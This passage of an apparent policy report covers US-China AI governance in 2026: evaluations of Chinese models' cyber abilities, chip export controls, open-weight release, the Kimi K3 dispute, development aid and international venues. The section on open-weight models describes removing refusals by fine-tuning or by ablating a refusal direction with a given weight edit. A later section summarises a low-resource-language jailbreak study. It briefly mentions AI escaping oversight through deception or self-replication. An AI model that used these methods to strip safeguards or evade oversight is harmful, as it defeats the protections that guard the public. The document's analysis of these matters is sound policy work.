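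According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performs as well as American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and DeepSeek could not have trained on the unpublished ones. But that estimate is an average that gives five subjects equal weight, and the gap varies widely between them. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and came close in science. It was far behind in cyber tasks (32% against 71%), in rewriting software in another language (44% against 78%) and on abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). For frontier risk, the gap in cyber tasks matters more than the result in mathematics.

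CAISI has also published a result that favoured China. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. An agency that produced only propaganda is unlikely to have published the 2026 result.

The political tests are harder to defend as safety research. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI counts this as censorship, while a Chinese regulator enforcing "core socialist values" would count the same answers as compliance and might worry more about the English ones. Disagreement over such questions would probably end any joint testing programme that included them.

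The Kimi K3 test is closer to something both governments could use. The model was released on July 16, 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. Part of it used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

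In the other part, K3 attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a way through. The result therefore shows that K3 can break into small, badly protected systems, but it doesn't show that K3 could take down a bank.

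The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do but don't show what an ordinary user could get from each.

Chinese officials do not seem to have answered these results in detail. The closest reply is spokesperson Mao Ning's more general response to reports that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). She objected to stretching the concept of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies, but did not discuss whether DeepSeek was secure.

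A blunter commentary in the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* in September 2026 introduced a translation of a CNAS report that calls for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The commentary described the "security threats" in such reports as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China. Lutnick's remarks make that suspicion reasonable, but they don't discredit the K3 scores. A Chinese laboratory could check the ExploitBench result itself because the benchmark is public.

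### The chip controls after November 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, the "AI Diffusion Rule". The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 Trump administration officials said they would not enforce the rule.

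US officials then relaxed part of the ban on chips. In January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Buyers have to screen their customers, an independent laboratory has to test each shipment before it leaves the US, and the applicant has to list remote users in China and several other countries. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

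Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is mainly about closing that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries abroad count too.
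- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count as one.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need licences, except in qualifying cases where the final user is American.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

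Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Because companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips, the rule also covers much smaller projects, including a fair amount of ordinary commercial use.

The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could still restrict particular models.

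### Whether the controls make AI safer

The American case for export controls rests on the huge amount of computing power needed to train a frontier model. With fewer chips, Chinese developers reach a given capability later, and so do Chinese military users and anyone who downloads their models. The delay gives defenders time to repair flaws that American models have already found. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule explicitly aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule more modestly, as a way to stop companies getting around existing limits.

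The eight-month gap fits this argument but doesn't prove it, since American companies also have more money and an earlier start. A more basic weakness is that the controls don't depend on how safe a Chinese developer is. The January conditions concern military use, customers and the chips themselves. A Chinese company that tested its models thoroughly would get no more chips than one that did no testing, so the controls give neither a reason to improve. They may even make things worse if a company short of chips does less safety testing to save them.

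Chinese officials make a different argument, about trust. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that Guo accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries. The Commerce Ministry claimed that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

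Xiao had made a more practical version of the argument in September, advising both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did almost the opposite when the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council had jointly directed the writing of the rule, and the Treasury also leads the AI talks with China. A Chinese negotiator would find it hard to treat safety and chips as separate subjects when the same department handles both.

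Still, the meeting went ahead and was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and Trump's praise for his "very special relationship" with Xi. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day. So the claim that chip controls destroy safety talks looks wrong so far. More plausibly, they limit what each side will reveal, though that is much harder to observe.

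### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Chip controls can delay a model, but they can't do much about one whose weights are already on the internet. Developers normally train a model to refuse certain requests and add safeguards on their own servers, where they filter questions and answers, have staff watch for misuse, and can close accounts.

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy loses the second kind immediately, because the requests never reach the developer. Only the trained refusals remain, and there are at least two ways to remove those:

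1. The user can train the model a little further on examples in which it answers harmful requests. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training.
2. The user can edit the weights directly. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction, *r*, in the model's internal calculations. Replacing each relevant weight matrix *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W* removes that direction. The model then mostly stops refusing and keeps nearly all its other abilities.

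CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how robust they are.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute did this with small models, which then resisted extensive retraining on biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and it is unclear how well the method works for much larger models.

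A company that finds a serious problem in a closed model can change it for everyone overnight or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable. If the model is open, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers. Copies can appear quickly. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by July 27, and by July 29 another account on the hosting site Hugging Face had its own copy of the K3 page.

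The size of the largest open-weight models gives some protection against misuse. Moonshot AI lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at four bits each, which comes to about 1.5 terabytes. That fits on a cheap hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of data-centre chips. A lone attacker would probably have to rent one, and the company renting it out might notice the misuse. Smaller models lack this protection, and they keep getting better.

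### Who supports open models

China's leaders present open models as a contribution to the world, especially to poorer countries. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads. The official safety framework warns that flaws in a base model can pass to everything built on it, but Beijing has treated this as a risk to manage rather than a reason to stop releases.

The US also promotes open models. Trump's AI Action Plan encourages American developers to release them, partly so that other countries build on American technology. The American objection is therefore mostly to Chinese open models. In a November 20 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) calls their distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. The committee also admits that the US has no open model that competes on price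 and performance, and its first recommendation is to build one.

The criticisms that open models can be misused and that they create dependence on China need different answers. An American open model would solve the dependence problem, but if anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable model, it would be just as dangerous as a Chinese one.

The EU's rules depend on a model's capability rather than its nationality. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Moonshot's K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, so K3 has probably passed the threshold. The Act would then require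 Moonshot to assess and reduce K3's risks if it offers the model in the EU. But European officials couldn't recall the weights once they were released.

The UK has no law specifically about open-weight models. Its AI Security Institute tests them and studies safeguards that are harder to remove. This work is useful but doesn't settle when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

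Kimi K3 brought together the arguments about chips, openness and copying. On July 22, 2026, six days after its release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), he said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, "likely" for training. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, disagreed. Four months later, the Commerce Department put Thailand on its list of countries that need licences.

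Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports his claim that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and changed how it accessed them to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes the alleged copying as large-scale.

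*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers were sceptical. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Fable was available for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared on July 16 (about three days in June, then again from the end of the month), so Moonshot can't have built the whole model on Fable's answers. It could have used them for the final stages of training, which need much less data, so the accusation is possible but unproven.

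K3's cyber results also don't show whether it copied Fable's answers. K3 is weak at writing exploits, which could be because it copied a model with safeguards against sensitive cyber questions, but a model that Moonshot built entirely by itself might have the same weakness.

If large-scale distillation occurred, it would matter for safety as well as business, because a rival could copy many of a model's abilities without its developer's monitoring or account checks, then publish the result. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable closed would then have protected people less than it appeared to. The House committee goes further than Kratsios and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. CAISI's tests neither confirm nor refute this, because they measure what Chinese models can do, not where those abilities came from.

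Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Xiao reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open-source models altogether. US officials also considered extra security reviews for Chinese and open-weight systems.

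Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have imposed a general ban on open release in 2026. The Diffusion Rule, since repealed, covered only closed weights, and Trump's June order can't be used to authorise a mandatory licence. American restrictions have mostly limited who may use Chinese models, as with DeepSeek on government devices. The Chinese company Moonshot openly released its strongest model in July, and in late November the House committee still described open release as a Chinese strategy with state backing. Beijing could be discussing limits in private, particularly as Chinese models get better at cyber attack, but there is little public sign of it.

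A ban on American companies using K3 would reduce dependence on Moonshot, but it would not stop a criminal who has a copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at particular chokepoints. One is the computing power needed to train the next model, and another is probably the data centres that can run a model as large as K3. K3's weights could have been kept from criminals only before Moonshot published them, and the decision to publish belonged to Moonshot and the Chinese government.

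## Aid and access for developing countries against priority for extreme risks

China's offer to poorer countries includes free models such as Kimi K3. Western officials discussing frontier risk focus mostly on how dangerous the strongest models are. Chinese officials also ask who gets to use them, and treat unequal access as a failure of governance.

### Why Beijing calls lack of access a governance failure

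The argument for aid and access starts from the idea that a country without its own engineers, data or chips can't take much part in writing rules for AI. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun making this point about the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He also said that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for "independent AI development". In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi warned against creating "new historical injustice" in AI.

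Chinese scholars make the link more explicit. Fang, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, list a "rules gap" as one of six parts of the divide, alongside gaps in computing power, data and skills. Their report came out under a programme of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, so it is a fair guide to the views the Chinese government welcomes.

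A safety rule could fairly easily put latecomers at a lasting disadvantage. If governments banned training models larger than today's largest, American and Chinese companies would keep the models they have, and a Brazilian company could never overtake them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

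So far, the rules on frontier risk have done little of this. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations catches only very large models, and few if any developers in poorer countries come near it. Chips are a much bigger obstacle. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), a Fudan University report by Cai and Guan (2026), likewise starts with computing power and chips, which it says decide who can enter the field, and lists pressure to adapt to other countries' rules later. The complaint about rules also applies to China, which is one of the leading states.

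### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on July 1. Neither is binding, and both exclude military AI. They overlap a great deal, as one can see by comparing UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) with UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024):

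| | US-led text | China-led text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Bridge AI divides and promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Bridge AI divides and build capacity in developing countries |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Testing | Encourages it before deployment | Mentions it only as a stage in a system's life |
| Incident reporting | Encourages it by users and third parties | No provision |
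| Human rights | Asks states to stop using systems that can't comply | Requires respect for them in general terms |
| Markets | An "enabling environment" for AI | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

The shared phrase on technology transfer means that no owner has to hand anything over.

Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reports that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one. Both Lederer and a legal analysis, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), say that Washington supported the Chinese resolution, but neither describes it as a co-sponsor, as people sometimes do. Developing countries did not have to choose between the two resolutions. Zambia was among the first sponsors of the American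 draft, and in September 2024 it co-hosted China's UN meeting on capacity building.

The American and Chinese resolutions were both mainly about development, which is partly why the two governments could support each other's. According to the United Nations record, the US representative spoke of existential challenges when introducing the American resolution, but its text mentions only accidents and malicious actors, in general terms. Neither resolution names loss of control or AI help with weapons.

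China and the United States still disagreed about what the resolution's call for a non-discriminatory business environment meant. On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, cited that clause against a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The United States could answer that the clause covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, a phrase taken from its own resolution. A government can therefore argue that the clause doesn't protect investments or exports it considers dangerous.

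### What China has promised and what it has delivered

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the meeting with Zambia on September 25, 2024. Geopolitechs reports that high-level representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended. The plan promised ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, along with cooperation on infrastructure, data and AI safety.

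Xi's offers in July 2026 were larger. China will provide 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including ASEAN and the African Union, and bring its MAZU weather-warning system to 30 countries. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, the places come to roughly eight per country per year. Xi did not say how long the courses would last, and he attached no sum of money or amount of computing power to the offers. On the same day, China's economic planners and other departments issued a plan that calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify an amount of computing power either.

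Evidence of delivery comes mostly from Chinese state media. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) describes shrimp farms in Cambodia's Takeo Province where drones feed the shrimp and sensors check the water. It says farmers have more than tripled their income per hectare. If so, this is a real benefit, but it has little to do with frontier AI, and one pilot scheme can't show how typical the result is. In October 2026 China released a progress report on the 2024 plan. Xinhua's account of Guo's remarks on the report includes no figures for people trained or money spent.

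### What Western governments offer

American policy has moved from aid towards sales. In September 2024, two days before Wang announced his plan, Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented a partnership in which American technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. The Trump administration has since closed the US aid agency, USAID, and the main US offer to these countries is now an export programme, which the administration renamed the American SI Exports Program.

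The programme works in three steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package, which covers everything from chips and data to models, security and applications.
2. The Commerce Department chooses packages that fit US security and foreign policy aims. It received 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).
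3. American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign buyers. The sellers may get faster export licences and help with federal financing.

In November the department picked 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them and that selection brings government support but not a contract. A second route, for single deals that don't need the full stack, opened on November 30, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The programme makes the tie to suppliers explicit by excluding Chinese companies and technologies, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains.

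The US Commerce Department named the consortia on November 16. Three days later the new chip rule, which covers Indonesia, took effect. A buyer in Jakarta now faces a new licence requirement, and the department offers quicker licences if the buyer chooses an American package. Chinese diplomats could cite this as a strong example of what they argue.

European offers are closer to ordinary development policy. The UK put £38 million into an £80 million partnership on AI for development, announced with Canada and other funders in 2023. The partnership funds research laboratories at African universities, work on African languages and help with drafting national rules. British aid is legally untied, so recipients don't have to buy from British companies, but the help with regulation gives Britain some influence over standards. The EU works mainly through Global Gateway, its infrastructure programme,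 which ties projects to European standards. In June 2025 the European Commission also proposed a "Tech Business Offer", which looks rather like a milder version of the American programme and would package European technology, including AI, for partner countries.

| Offer | Pledge | Tied to | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2026 | 5,000 places, six sets of centres, MAZU in 30 countries | No published condition; Chinese systems dominate | Individual projects; no total for the new places |
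| US export programme | Government backing for 33 packages | American-led suppliers, no Chinese technology | Consortia chosen; selection awards no contracts |
| UK | £38 million | Research and national rule-making | Grants to African researchers and institutions |
| EU Global Gateway | €300 billion of investment by 2027, for all sectors | European standards | €306 billion mobilised by October 2025, according to the Commission; only a small part concerns AI |

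The sums can't be compared directly. Global Gateway's total includes railways, power lines and private money, and a training place has no published price.

### How the two priorities compete

Aid for developing countries and work on extreme risks compete first for money. In 2023 the UK gave £100 million to the team that became its AI Security Institute, more than twice what it put into AI for development. A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for it. But in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), governments asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account. Guterres finished his report on those options by the September 2025 deadline, but it left possible donors to decide who would pay.

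Aid and access for developing countries also compete with extreme risks for agenda time. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The February 2026 meeting in the same series, held in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit, and development was much more central.

The best documented dispute over wording came between those two meetings, at the Paris summit in February 2025, where equity and safety divided the UK from France more visibly than China from the West. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration that put AI accessibility and the digital divide first among its priorities. The UK refused to sign. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". The US also refused, but Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive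 regulation in his speech there, so the US was not asking for more on extreme risks.

Drafters can avoid the conflict by including both subjects in mild terms. In July 2026, APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group that includes China and the US, issued a statement from Chengdu that encourages safety-first development, open-source models with strong safeguards, and capacity building (APEC, 2026). The statement doesn't define strong safeguards, promise any money, or give guidance on how to divide a budget between safety and capacity building.

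### Development policy, a bid for influence, or both

China's offers could be sincere development policy. Officials have repeated the same themes since Xi's 2023 initiative, and many recipients want what China is offering. Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul told the Shanghai conference that emerging economies must be contributors to AI, "not merely consumers of technology developed elsewhere", according to Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026). Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet praised China's help with capacity building. Xinhua had reason to choose friendly remarks, but African governments have said similar things at meetings that China did not host. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion African AI fund.

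The offers could also be a bid for votes and customers. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are a large majority. Engineers who train on Chinese systems may later buy them. Even at an assumed but plausible $10,000 each, the 5,000 places would cost only $50 million over five years. Chinese experts know about this suspicion. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua, discussed whether Americans see WAICO, the new Shanghai-based organisation, as a geopolitical instrument or a public good.

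Both motives are probably at work, and they don't have to conflict. A farmer in Takeo can earn more while a Chinese supplier gains a customer. Guo's talk of independence would be easier to believe if China also trained people to use rival systems, or let them choose their own. The motive behind the American programme is clearer because officials state it openly. Commerce official David Fogel called AI exports "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will endorse deals the companies would have made anyway.

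### Capacity building as a safety measure

The two priorities conflict less if some of the aid pays for safety work. The 2024 American resolution already combines them by asking states to help developing countries take part in AI and to make sure that systems everywhere are safe. It also encourages testing and incident reporting.

Language is one reason this could matter. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused almost all of the requests in English, but the researchers got past its safeguards on 79% of them by trying several of these languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou may still miss a weakness that a Zulu-speaking tester would find quickly. Kenya and Singapore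 joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and the network has since run joint tests in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay.

A similar argument applies to incident reporting. An AI agent that escapes its operator, or a criminal using a downloaded model, may first cause trouble at a bank in Nairobi. If nobody there can recognise what happened or knows whom to call, the US and Chinese governments will hear about it late. Governments that have benefited from AI may also be more willing to enforce rules on misuse, which matters if attackers look for the least protected country.

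The argument has limits, because training someone to run a drone on a shrimp farm doesn't prepare them to test whether a model can help with pathogens. Neither Xi nor the Commerce Department has set aside part of their offers for testing, and some tests use information that governments won't share widely. The African Union is interested in reducing risks, which its 2024 AI strategy treats as one of five main areas, alongside building capabilities. But public laboratories in most African countries still lack the computing power to run a model as large as Kimi K3 and test it independently.

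## The United Nations, summits and clubs as places to set rules

Developing countries have most of the votes at the UN but almost none of the companies that build frontier models. The choice of venue therefore affects who writes the rules and what they cover. China wants the UN to be the main venue. The EU supports the UN's work but also writes rules with its allies, while the US now opposes global rules in any venue.

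| Venue | Who may join | How it decides | Work on frontier risk | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members; companies and civil society attend | It takes no decisions; the co-chairs write a summary | Little so far | Takes part | Takes part |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Countries the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign a voluntary text | Two early declarations and a set of company pledges | Takes part | Takes part |
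| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members, by invitation | Agreement among members | Joint tests of models | Outside | Member |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | Voluntary code for developers | Outside | Member |
| Pax Silica | Partners the US accepts | Non-binding declaration, led by the US | None on testing; it deals with supply chains | Outside | Leader |
| WAICO | Any state, if the Council approves | Consensus, or failing that a two-thirds vote | None yet | Host | Outside |

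Governments have done most of their detailed work on frontier risk in groups without China. The summits are the main exception, but China did not sign the most specific text they produced.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel that reports to it. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate to discuss cooperation, share best practices and help close digital divides. The quoted wording does not give the Dialogue power to adopt rules.

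El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Delegations came from 163 countries, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports, and more than 60 ministers attended. No other meeting on AI governance has drawn nearly as many countries.

The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first two are AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE's list of recurring themes adds human rights and children, but not loss of control over AI or AI's help with weapons. Secretary-General Guterres did ask that any future agreement put safety first, but in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial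 AI governance system* (2026) he is mainly concerned with protecting children from manipulation and abuse.

China and the US both spoke, and they disagreed. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington warned against heavy regulation, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" and defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without taking sides. His definition would suit a government that wants to buy Chinese models without losing access to American chips.

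### Who signed at the four summits

The UK started the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The four main texts have attracted different signatories:

| Summit | Main text | China | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
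| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration by about 60 countries, with the EU | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by more than 80 countries, with the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the Bletchley summit, governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cyberattack, biotechnology and problems of control as areas of concern. This is still the strongest multilateral statement on frontier risk that both China and the US have signed. But China took part only in the first day's business. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

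The ministers in Seoul were more precise. They said a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it escaped human oversight through deception or self-replication. This was close to what scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier. The ministers also wanted to work out thresholds for these risks before the next summit. Chinese officials attended but did not sign, and the reasons are unclear. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, did sign the companies' safety commitments, so the subject can't have been completely off limits.

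The Paris declaration left out the thresholds, and the UK and the US refused to sign it for opposite reasons. In New Delhi, both countries joined China in signing a text that called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives, but did not require anyone to test a model or withhold one.

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that everyone signs a text that requires little. The Bletchley text described risks without requiring anyone to act on them, and the New Delhi text mostly welcomed voluntary projects. The Seoul text implied future limits and came largely from the US and its partners, so China had less reason to sign. The change of US president also matters, since Biden's officials might well have signed in Paris. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Trump's officials signed in New Delhi a year later, as did the same British government that had refused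 in Paris.

On this evidence, the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress on frontier risk. The New Delhi text has about three times as many signatures as the Seoul text but contains much less about frontier risk.

### The clubs without China

The countries that met on the second day at Bletchley also formed most of the network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name as the American institute had done six months before.

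The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which shows how much a score depends on the tester, but the network doesn't set rules. They have tested AI agents this way as well as models in several languages. A regulator would need this kind of work to enforce a threshold, so China's absence is a practical disadvantage for both sides. China set up CnAISDA partly because it wanted an invitation, but CnAISDA is still outside the network.

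In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, as part of the "Hiroshima process" it had begun that May. Companies that follow the code are expected to look for risks that include help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. They can report on how they follow it through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and about 20 organisations did so in the first round in 2025. Chinese laboratories had no part in writing the code.

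The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Early partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the UK, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. The founding declaration refers to reducing "coercive dependencies" and protecting sensitive technology from "countries of concern". It doesn't name China, but China is clearly one of the countries meant.

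Pax Silica could affect frontier risk more than most declarations do, even though it has no programme for testing models. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and South Korea supplies memory chips, and Chinese laboratories need both. As with American export controls, it is disputed whether slowing those laboratories makes anyone safer. Beijing probably sees the group as the clearest example of what it means by an exclusive bloc.

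### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi repeated it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty establishing the organisation.

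WAICO's founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists only two founders under Europe, Belarus and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia. In November, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

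Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. With SESEC's account of the observer rules, the main provisions are:

- WAICO has four aims: AI that is available to all, a non-discriminatory environment for developing it, a narrower AI divide, and joint work on risks. It deals only with civilian AI.
- Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, training, coordinating rules and technical standards, and building open-source AI together.
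- A Council of all members takes the decisions and elects a chairperson. A Secretariat carries them out.
- The Council needs two-thirds of the members present. It decides by consensus, and if every effort at that fails, by two-thirds of those voting.
- Members pay according to the scale of the Universal Postal Union. Companies, individuals and other bodies may also contribute if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's aims.
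- Any state can apply to join. The Council may also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.
- A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

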